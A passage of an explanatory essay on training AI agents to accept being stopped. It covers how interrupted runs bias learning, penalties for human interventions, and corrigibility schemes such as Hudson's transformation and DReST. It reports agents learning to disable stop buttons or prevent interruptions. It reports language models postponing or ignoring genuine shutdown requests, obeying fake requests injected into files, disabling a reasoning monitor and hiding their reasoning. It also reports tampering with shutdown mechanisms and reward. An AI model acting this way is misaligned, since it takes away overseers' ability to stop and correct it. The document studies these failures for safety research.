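Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. In the original example, a cap of 2 gives Direct a value of about 8.3, and Detour comes out ahead only if the cap is above 2.5. Statisticians often use stabilised weights instead, which replace the 1 in the numerator with the average chance of remaining in the study. In the weather example, this changes the weights from 1 and 5 to 0.6 and 3. The weighted average stays at 7 and is no less noisy, because every weight shrinks by the same factor.

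Stabilising matters when one model has to fit many cases. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) found in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* that stabilising usually made estimates more precise but could increase bias if the outcome model was wrong. A value table gains little from stabilising because it has a separate entry for each case. A neural network shares parameters between cases, so stabilising could help it but could also increase its bias.

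Bootstrapping needs less data here. All runs in foul weather earn 4, so a tabular learner can learn the value of foul weather from just one that finishes. If returns in foul weather varied, it would need more finished runs. A neural network can estimate the value without any finished foul-weather runs, by extrapolating from fair weather, but its estimate would probably be too high.

If the overseer stops every run in foul weather, the weight is undefined (1/0) and the table's entry for foul weather never changes. The overseer's rule then breaks the second condition completely, no matter how long the log is. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by making some stops fail during learning. Where a failed stop would be dangerous, the uninterrupted runs have to come from a simulator or a restored snapshot. A snapshot also preserves the weather, so nobody needs to have recorded it.

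### Dropping an episode or dropping a step

Deleting a stopped run also deletes the steps that led up to the stop. A designer could instead delete only the step at which the stop took effect. Suppose the state records the weather and the stop forces a Wait, so that a stopped foul run has two entries in the log:

- At the start, Direct leads to foul weather.
- In foul weather, the stop forces Wait.

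If the designer deletes the second entry and keeps the first, Direct still leads to foul weather half the time in the log. The value of foul weather is 4, calculated from the foul runs that finished, so Direct is worth 7. If the designer deletes both entries, foul weather follows only 10 of the 60 remaining Direct choices, and Direct is worth 10 · 5/6 + 4 · 1/6 = 9.

Orseau and Armstrong warn about removing interrupted histories and refer to a similar example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent can take action b, worth γ/2, or action a, worth γ/3. Action a leads to an intermediate state and then to either a good state or a bad one. Whenever the agent enters the bad state, an interruption occurs and the software deletes the whole episode. In the remaining episodes, the intermediate state always leads to the good one. The estimate for a therefore rises to 2γ/3, and the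 learner now prefers the action that leads to more interruptions. The bias remains even if interruption is very likely rather than certain.

The agent in this example can observe every state, so hidden causes don't contribute to the error. All of it comes from deleting the earlier step because of what happened afterward. Medical statisticians have reached a similar conclusion about clinical trials. Xuan and colleagues prefer to cut a patient's record at the point of departure, because excluding the patient altogether wastes the earlier data and introduces its own bias.

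### Several learners at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, gives a proof that supports deleting single steps in a setting with several agents. It describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob, behind him, never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car loses a little reward for tailgating but earns more overall, so it learns to prevent interruptions to Adam's car by tailgating.

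Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares a learner with the best possible policy. With several learners, the best policy for each one depends on what the others do, and they may never settle on anything, even without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn:

- The agents keep trying every combination of actions in every state, even as the chance that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1.
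- Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next estimate don't depend on how often interruptions take effect.

Q-learning meets the second requirement if each agent records what all the agents did, but it can fail if each agent records only its own action. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent would choose 0 in 90% of rounds if left alone, but interruptions force it to choose 1 in 80% of rounds. Choosing 0 would earn the first agent an average of 0.9 without interruptions, but with them it earns only 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18. The first agent can't tell that interruptions lowered its reward, so it learns to choose 1.

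Their solution is to signal after each step whether anyone interrupted any agent, and to delete the steps where someone did. In the game, the remaining rounds give 0.9 again. They prove that this meets both requirements, but the proof doesn't show that the agents converge to the best behaviour. Interruptions also make some states more common than others, so they can still influence which of several stable outcomes the agents reach.

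This is consistent with Orseau and Armstrong's warning. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, an interruption at a step doesn't depend on the reward or next state that follows, so deleting interrupted steps leaves a fair sample of outcomes. But deleting a whole episode because of a later stop biases the sample, because it selects the earlier steps by their outcomes.

The distinction depends on how the designer selects the steps to delete, and the number of steps matters only through that selection. In their appendix, El Mhamdi and colleagues show that deleting single steps also causes bias if the designer chooses them by where they lead. If the designer deletes every step that ends in a particular state, the agent learns that it can't reach that state. Hidden weather causes the same problem because the overseer stops the steps that would have earned 4, and deleting only those steps leaves Go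 with an average of 9.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

All these corrections are meant to recover 7, the average reward that Direct would have earned. But the overseer may have stopped the foul runs for a reason that the reward doesn't include. In that case, a learner that ignores its stops keeps doing what people have to stop, like the robot whose operator forgot to penalise falling off a cliff.

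A stop can be strong evidence of harm. Suppose one run in ten is doing damage that the reward misses, and the overseer stops 80% of those runs and 5% of the others. The overseer then stops 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of all runs, so a stop raises the probability of damage from 10% to 8/12.5 = 64%. A learner that follows the do-objective perfectly does not use this evidence.

The opposite approach treats each intervention as a punishment. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) train robots this way while a person watches and takes over when the robot does badly. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, with no reward for the task itself. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but one trained to avoid interventions can learn to stay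 out of such situations.

The approach works well in their tests. They compared it with DAgger, a standard method in which the learner copies an expert's corrections, and with HG-DAgger, a version in which the expert takes over when necessary. The simulated experts ranged from good to very poor, and each score below is an average across them. A score of 100 represents the performance of a strong reference policy.

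| Simulated task | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 78 | 54 | 41 | 35 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 37 | 30 | 67 |
| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 49 | 43 | 91 |

An agent that copies a poor expert inherits the expert's faults. When the expert on a hopping task scored about 15, HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108. The simulated expert judged the robot using a separate value function, which could be much better than the expert's own control of the robot. Luo and colleagues argue that people, too, are often better at judging than at controlling, since noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it.

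They also trained a real robot arm with a human operator. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded in 95% of tests.

The last column of the table complicates the explanation. Agents trained with random interventions still scored 91 at hopping, even though such interventions carry no information about how well the robot is doing. Something else must account for much of that score, perhaps the example data that training started from. The pen task gives clearer evidence that the timing of interventions matters, since random timing cut the score by more than half.

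Their theoretical guarantee also depends on that timing. It assumes that the expert usually intervenes when the robot's action is worse than the expert's own by more than some margin, and seldom otherwise. Under this assumption, the learned policy can be worse than the better of two policies, the expert's own and the one used to judge the robot, by at most an amount that grows with the margin.

### What the penalty teaches about the button

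In the weather example, RLIF assigns Direct a value of −0.4, because the overseer stops 40% of its runs, and assigns Detour 0. The agent therefore chooses Detour without a weather sensor or any reward for the task. In the gate example, RLIF assigns Direct −0.5 and Disable 0, so the agent disables the button. Disabling it lowers the task reward, but RLIF doesn't count that reward.

Adding the penalty to an ordinary task reward weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose a credit rule correctly values Direct at 10 in the gate example, and the designer then subtracts c for every stop. Direct is now worth 10 − c/2 and Disable is worth 9, so the agent disables the button whenever c is above 2.

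Luo and colleagues' experiments don't test for this, since the robot's tasks didn't involve access to the operator's controls. The robot did improve at the pen task, since its success rate rose as interventions became rarer. The fall in interventions alone would not have shown this, because blocking the operator also reduces interventions. Luo and colleagues call the safety of this kind of supervised exploration an important subject for future work.

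One answer to both objections is to use the stop as evidence about the reward without penalizing the stop itself. Suppose foul runs cause 10 units of harm that the reward omits, and there is no detour. The agent can take the direct route with the button working, or give up 1 unit of reward to disable the button first.

| What costs the agent 10 | Direct | Disable, then go direct |
|---|---|---|
| Each stop | 7 − 0.4 · 10 = 3 | 6 |
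| Each foul run, stopped or not | 7 − 0.5 · 10 = 2 | 6 − 0.5 · 10 = 1 |

If the penalty applies to the stop, the agent can avoid it by disabling the button. If the penalty applies to the foul run instead, the agent still learns from the stops that foul runs are bad, but it gains nothing by disabling the button and loses 1.

The designer would have to work out from past stops which behaviour is harmful, either by having people review the stopped runs or by training a model to predict where an overseer would step in. Luo and colleagues describe a similar approach by Kahn and colleagues (2020), in which a navigation system learns to predict where a user will halt the robot and then avoids those places.

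Such a model can bring back the original problem if its inputs include the state of the button. Nobody stops an agent whose button is disabled, so the model would learn that disabling the button makes any behaviour harmless. The designer would have to leave out that input and train the model only on steps where the overseer could see the agent and stop it. An agent that can hide its actions could still corrupt the data, because the model would learn from the overseer's failure to react.

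## What must be added for the agent to accept the stop

A correct credit rule values Direct at 10 and Disable at 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. That is enough at the gate, where the stop takes effect whatever the agent does. But many real stops depend on the agent's cooperation. An operator who types "stop now" to a software agent relies on the agent to halt itself, and a button press may go to a program that can cancel the stop.

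Suppose the agent at the gate can respond to a stop request by halting, which earns nothing, or by carrying on, which earns 10. The do-objective scores both options as if requests had no effect of their own, so carrying on scores 10 more. An agent trained on a perfect estimate of the do-objective would therefore leave the button connected but ignore the request.

If the stop instead takes effect unless the agent blocks it, blocking and not blocking score the same, because training scores the agent as if the stop had no effect. Any small advantage then determines the agent's choice, so it will block the stop if doing so saves it a second of work.

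The do-objective makes the agent indifferent to being stopped, meaning that it gains nothing by preventing a stop. But the objective gives the agent no reason to comply by stopping when someone asks.

### Being ready for a stop

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five requirements from *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015). Four match Thornley's formulation: the agent must shut down when asked, not prevent the request, not cause it, and otherwise pursue the task. The fifth is that any agents the agent creates must also respect shutdown commands.

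The do-objective gives the agent no reason to make the agents it creates stoppable. Suppose the agent can hand its work to a helper program, and building the helper without a stop button gives 0.1 more reward. The objective scores the agent as if stops had no effect, so the agent leaves the button out. For the same reason, it won't give up 0.1 reward to replace the battery in its own stop button.

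An agent trained as if the stop had no effect has no reason to leave its work in a safe state. For example, a crane may carry a load over a walkway on its way to a gate. Setting the load down before the gate carries a penalty of 1. If the crane is stopped with the load in the air, the load falls and does 20 units of damage. When half the runs are stopped, setting the load down prevents 10 units of damage on average. But each run is scored as if the load never fell, so the agent keeps it in the air to avoid the penalty.

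Carey and Everitt's analysis of human control, which Nayebi restates as three conditions, includes this kind of readiness. Obedience means the agent shuts down when the person asks. Vigilance means the person asks whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, given what they know. Caution means an immediate shutdown would do no harm on average. Together these guarantee that the person doesn't lose by using the agent, since the person lets it continue only when that looks better than a harmless stop. The agent influences all three conditions because it can keep the person informed or fail to. The causal indifference objective described earlier supplies some of this readiness by also scoring the agent in a world where someone always presses the button.

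Obedience alone does not guarantee the better outcome. In an example by Nayebi, continuing is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, but an inattentive person always tells the agent to continue. The agent waits for permission, tells the truth and does as it's told, so it continues and gets −2.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a benign goal wouldn't supply the missing reason to comply either. A goal of human welfare rules out killing the people who hold the switch, but the agent could still make them less likely to use it without hurting anyone, for example by becoming indispensable or influencing their decisions. The argument assumes the agent treats its goal as settled, whereas an agent that is unsure of its goal can learn something from being stopped.

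### How current models respond to a request

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured seven language models' compliance with shutdown requests. They cut off recordings of software agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and looked at what a model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

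The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In an earlier round, the researchers ran the coding and command-line tasks without the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during the command-line tasks. The table gives the results for those tasks.

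| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

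Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. Anyone who can put text in front of such an agent can therefore usually stop it. A designer wants the agent to obey only requests that arrive through an official channel, so the agent needs a way to recognise that channel.

Recognising a genuine stop request isn't always enough for the agent to accept it. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Some failures look less serious. In 18.5% of all failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the "postpone" action, which may have been a mistake in using the interface.

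Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would score as fully compliant. They also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The new study also doesn't show which credit rule produced the behaviour, because it didn't examine how developers had treated interrupted runs in training.

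### A bonus for accepting

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an ordinary reward into one that also favours compliance. It has four steps:

1. Give the agent a choice. Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts any stop request sent through the official channel and one that refuses it. Refusing costs nothing.
2. Learn the value of each action under the original reward, with the usual discounting, as if the agent refused requests and went on pursuing that reward.
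3. Reward both versions of the action with this value, and add a fixed bonus δ to the version that accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent compares only the immediate rewards of its options. Pay the reward after the agent has chosen but before the action takes place.

The table shows the result for the gate example with δ = 0.5.

| Option | Value under the original reward | Transformed reward |
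|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept stops | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable, refuse stops | 9 | 9 |
| Disable, accept stops | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original reward, the agent takes the direct route and refuses the stop. If the designer took away its ability to refuse, it would disable the button. Under the transformed reward, it takes the direct route and accepts. Disabling the button would lose 1 unit of reward for no gain, because the values are already calculated as if the agent could refuse without losing reward. The bonus δ then makes accepting better than refusing. Any positive δ gives the same ranking, since the agent can earn it on either route.

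A simpler idea is to give the agent a reward b each time it accepts a stop. Accepting on the direct route would then be worth 5 + b/2, which beats refusing only if b is above 10. But an agent that gives up 1 to guarantee a stop would get b − 1, which is the best option once b is above 12. The designer would therefore have to set b between 10 and 12, and the compensatory rewards discussed earlier also had to fall in a narrow range. The bonus in the transformation doesn't depend on whether a stop arrives, so provoking a stop is worth 10 − 1 + 0.5 = 9.5, and the agent loses by doing it.

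The discount factor must be 0 because the agent earns a bonus at every step. If later bonuses counted, the agent would lose them by being shut down and would again have a reason to avoid it. The agent can still plan ahead, because the values learned in step 2 include distant rewards.

Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts requests and, until one arrives, earns as much under the original reward as before. The proof assumes that neither the original reward nor the way the world reacts to the agent's actions depends on which goal the agent has. An extension penalizes the agent for creating other agents that would resist correction, but the designer has to supply a list of the actions that create such agents.

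The transformation inherits a weakness from the no-effect objective. Suppose again that each press sets off an alarm that lowers a run's reward from 10 to 7. Going direct and refusing is then worth 8.5, so refusing no longer preserves the full reward. With the bonus, Direct earns 9 and Disable earns 9.5, so the agent would disable the button first and then accept any request that still got through.

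In Hudson's scheme, the original reward has to cover Carey and Everitt's other two conditions, keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless. The agent learns its values as if it refused every stop request, so a penalty for dropping the load during a stop would never affect them. The designer would instead have to reward the crane for keeping its load low, whether or not a stop comes.

### Two gridworlds and a prompt

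Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch gridworld. The agent crosses two tiles on the way to a goal worth 32, and each tile triggers a shutdown 90% of the time. Only one tile belongs to the official channel, but each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unofficial tile and accept shutdown from the official one. Most agents could refuse the official shutdown but not the unofficial one.

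Hudson trained five kinds of agent, each with 64 random seeds. The table shows how often each kind accepted the official shutdown and how often it pressed the button that disables the official tile.

| Training | Accepted, both tiles active | Accepted, official tile only | Pressed the button, both active | Pressed the button, official only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation, δ = 8 | 89% | 92% | 3% | 0% |
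| Standard actor-critic | 6% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Reward of 2 for an accepted shutdown | 6% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Reward of 128 for an accepted shutdown | 9% | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 2% | 63% | 80% |

The tile triggers a request only 90% of the time, so the 89% and 92% in the first row are close to the maximum possible. The 80% in the last row is the result mentioned earlier for agents that couldn't refuse.

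The agents in the fourth row didn't learn what their reward favoured. An accepted shutdown gave them 128, four times the value of the goal, so the best policy was to accept every request and even to step back onto the tile until one came. Yet they refused in at least three-quarters of runs. All the agents had started with 512 example runs in which they refused every request, and they had only 1,024 further episodes to change. The transformation gives its bonus at every step, even when no request comes, so agents get many more chances to learn to accept. The experiment is good evidence that agents learn the transformed goal easily, but weaker evidence about where the other rewards would lead after longer training.

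In the second experiment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that would replace the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The agent should pick fruit whether or not it is supervised, and accept the update when it comes.

Standard agents refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.3 pieces per run instead of about 8, and their total of ripe fruit was a third lower. With the transformation, agents accepted the update 98% of the time when fruit was plentiful and 95% when it was scarce.

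A large reward for each accepted update did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Hudson gives two different explanations for the drop. The main text says these agents often passed up ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, which would mean they had an incentive to seek stops. An appendix says they didn't learn to hunt for updates and attributes the drop to the reward being rare.

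Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models worked on coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected cheating. When given a way to disable the monitor, the models used it in 73.4% of cases, compared with 1.0% when the prompt described the transformed goal. But that prompt also explicitly instructed the models not to disable the monitor, so the drop may show only that they follow instructions. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%, though nearly all of those had come from a single model, Kimi-K2.5. None of the three models was trained on the transformed reward, which Hudson lists as future work.

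### Learning what refusal is worth

In an online discussion of the transformation, a commenter asked how it could work with policy gradients, where the policy chooses actions at random. Hudson proposed sampling several actions, averaging their transformed rewards weighted by their probabilities, and making those that score above the average more likely. In the gate example, if all four options are equally likely, the average is 9.75. Going direct and accepting scores 0.75 above that, so its probability rises the most. He added that a language model wouldn't need a value for every possible action, only a value estimate before and after the text that makes up the action.

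The commenter's other objection was about safety. The learner has to find out what refusing is worth, and learning this by experience takes many runs in which the agent overrides people, which seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model that understands the world well would need fewer such runs, and that training outside a simulation is a problem for advanced AI in general. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because most training methods don't require an agent to practise overriding its operators.

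The paper's better answer is to use each uninterrupted run to update the value of both accepting and refusing, since the two lead to the same outcome if no request arrives. At the gate, the learner can then find out from the Direct runs that get through that refusing is worth 10, so nobody has to let the agent refuse a request.

This shortcut uses finished runs to stand in for stopped ones, so it fails when the overseer stops runs for a reason the agent can't see. In the weather example, the finished Direct runs average 9, although going direct and refusing every stop would earn only 7. The agent would therefore choose Direct over the Detour, which is worth 8. It would accept its stops but keep heading into bad weather. Some runs in which the agent actually refuses a stop would correct the estimate, but the commenter was worried about those runs.

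A trained model may not pursue its reward at all. Hudson argues that the transformation should help even then, because training always reinforces the accepting version of an action more than the refusing one.

### Neutral between short runs and long ones

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the missing continuation by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, as in Thorstad's coin game. A stopped run then never has to be compared with a finished one. Once the agent has picked a length at random, it should do as well as possible in a run of that length.

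Their reward function is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times in a row, without any memory of earlier rounds. In each one it collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1.

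Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run, and the power of λ discourages repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen three long runs and one short run. In the fifth round, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, for a short one. An agent that remembers its earlier choices could alternate between the two lengths, but the best an agent without memory can do is choose each length with probability one half.

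The team trained agents with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C for 100 million steps and tested them in gridworlds they hadn't seen. They also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a multiple-choice version, using a method that, like GRPO, compares each answer with others in its group. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two.

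| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

An agent would score 0.75 for neutrality by choosing one length 21% of the time and the other 79%. An agent that takes the short run and collects every coin within reach gets the maximum usefulness score, even if the long run offered twice as many, so the DReST agents' higher usefulness doesn't mean that they collected more coins overall. The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those gridworlds.

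The language models also faced 100 scenarios in which they could earn more by influencing a human overseer and weakening the overseer's control. The model trained on the ordinary reward did this 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. That is a large drop, but 47% is also roughly the rate expected from an agent that chooses between the two options at random, and few operators would be satisfied with it.

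The case for safety depends on a principle called Neutrality+, which Thornley derives from neutrality between lengths plus some other conditions. It applies when each option could lead to the same set of run lengths. The agent adds the reward it expects from a short run to the reward it expects from a long run, ignoring how likely each is, and picks the option with the highest total. In the gate example, Disable always leads to a long run, so the principle doesn't apply. But if a stop still gets through now and then, Disable earns −1 in a short run and 9 in a long one, for a total of 8. Direct earns 0 and 10, for a total of 10, so the agent goes direct. By the same reasoning, the agent wouldn't resist a stop that has already arrived if resisting reduced its reward. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their agents follow this principle.

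Hudson criticizes the approach because it can reduce performance, which is the safety tax that Thorstad describes, and because it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose an agent has received a shutdown command that works 99.9% of the time. It can use its last step to tidy up, worth 2 if it shuts down, or to prepare for more work, worth 3 if it survives. Tidying up is worth almost 2 on average and preparing is worth 0.003, but an agent that ignores the probabilities compares 2 with 3 and prepares for more work.

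### Whether one reward can meet every requirement

DReST and the corrigibility transformation both train the agent on a single number. Nayebi claims that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the requirements from 2015 if the agent maximises its discounted sum. The claim covers a class of environments with three features:

- Shutting down leads to a state with a reward of 0 forever.
- The agent can tamper with its reward. After that, it receives a constant reward at every step that is more than twice the highest genuine one.
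- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

The proof has three steps. If continuing is worth more than 0, the agent doesn't shut down. If tampering yields more reward than any honest work, the agent tampers. If a valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent goes through that state to get it. The third step doesn't fit with the second, since an agent that can tamper would get more reward by doing so immediately and wouldn't need the resource. The first two steps hold without the third.

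The result depends largely on three assumptions. The first fixes the reward for shutdown at 0, although a designer could choose to reward shutdown. The second is that the agent cares about the reward it will receive after tampering, rather than how its present reward function would score the outcome. The third is that the reward function already assigns the wrong values to catastrophes. The result is a fair warning about combining a careless reward with an agent that can rewrite it, but it doesn't show that a careful reward must fail.

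Nayebi's result also doesn't apply to Hudson's transformation. The result requires a discount factor above 0, but Hudson sets it to 0 and gives the reward before the action takes place, so later tampering can't increase the reward.

Nayebi's own solution gives the agent five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety. If task rewards lie between −10 and 10 and the side-effect penalty is either 0 or −1, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions. The agent then gains 86 on the first score by waiting for approval, while acting without it could gain at most 85 from truthfulness, side effects and the task combined.

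The agent still maximises a single number, the weighted sum. This doesn't contradict the impossibility claim, because the game in which Nayebi proves that the weights work has no tampering action. The rules also shut the agent down whenever the person says no, so the reward has to make the agent ask first but doesn't have to make it accept the answer.

The guarantee weakens when the agent acts over many steps, because each safety margin then has to exceed the largest possible sum of later rewards. Nayebi notes that raising the first margin's weight achieves this only if the discount factor is below 1/2, and suggests limiting the size of rewards otherwise. The margin for side effects requires a discount factor below 1/9, because its weight is the smallest of the four safety weights and so makes up less than a quarter of their sum. At 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of its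 value. That makes the agent nearly as short-sighted as Hudson's, but without the learned long-run values that let Hudson's agent plan ahead.
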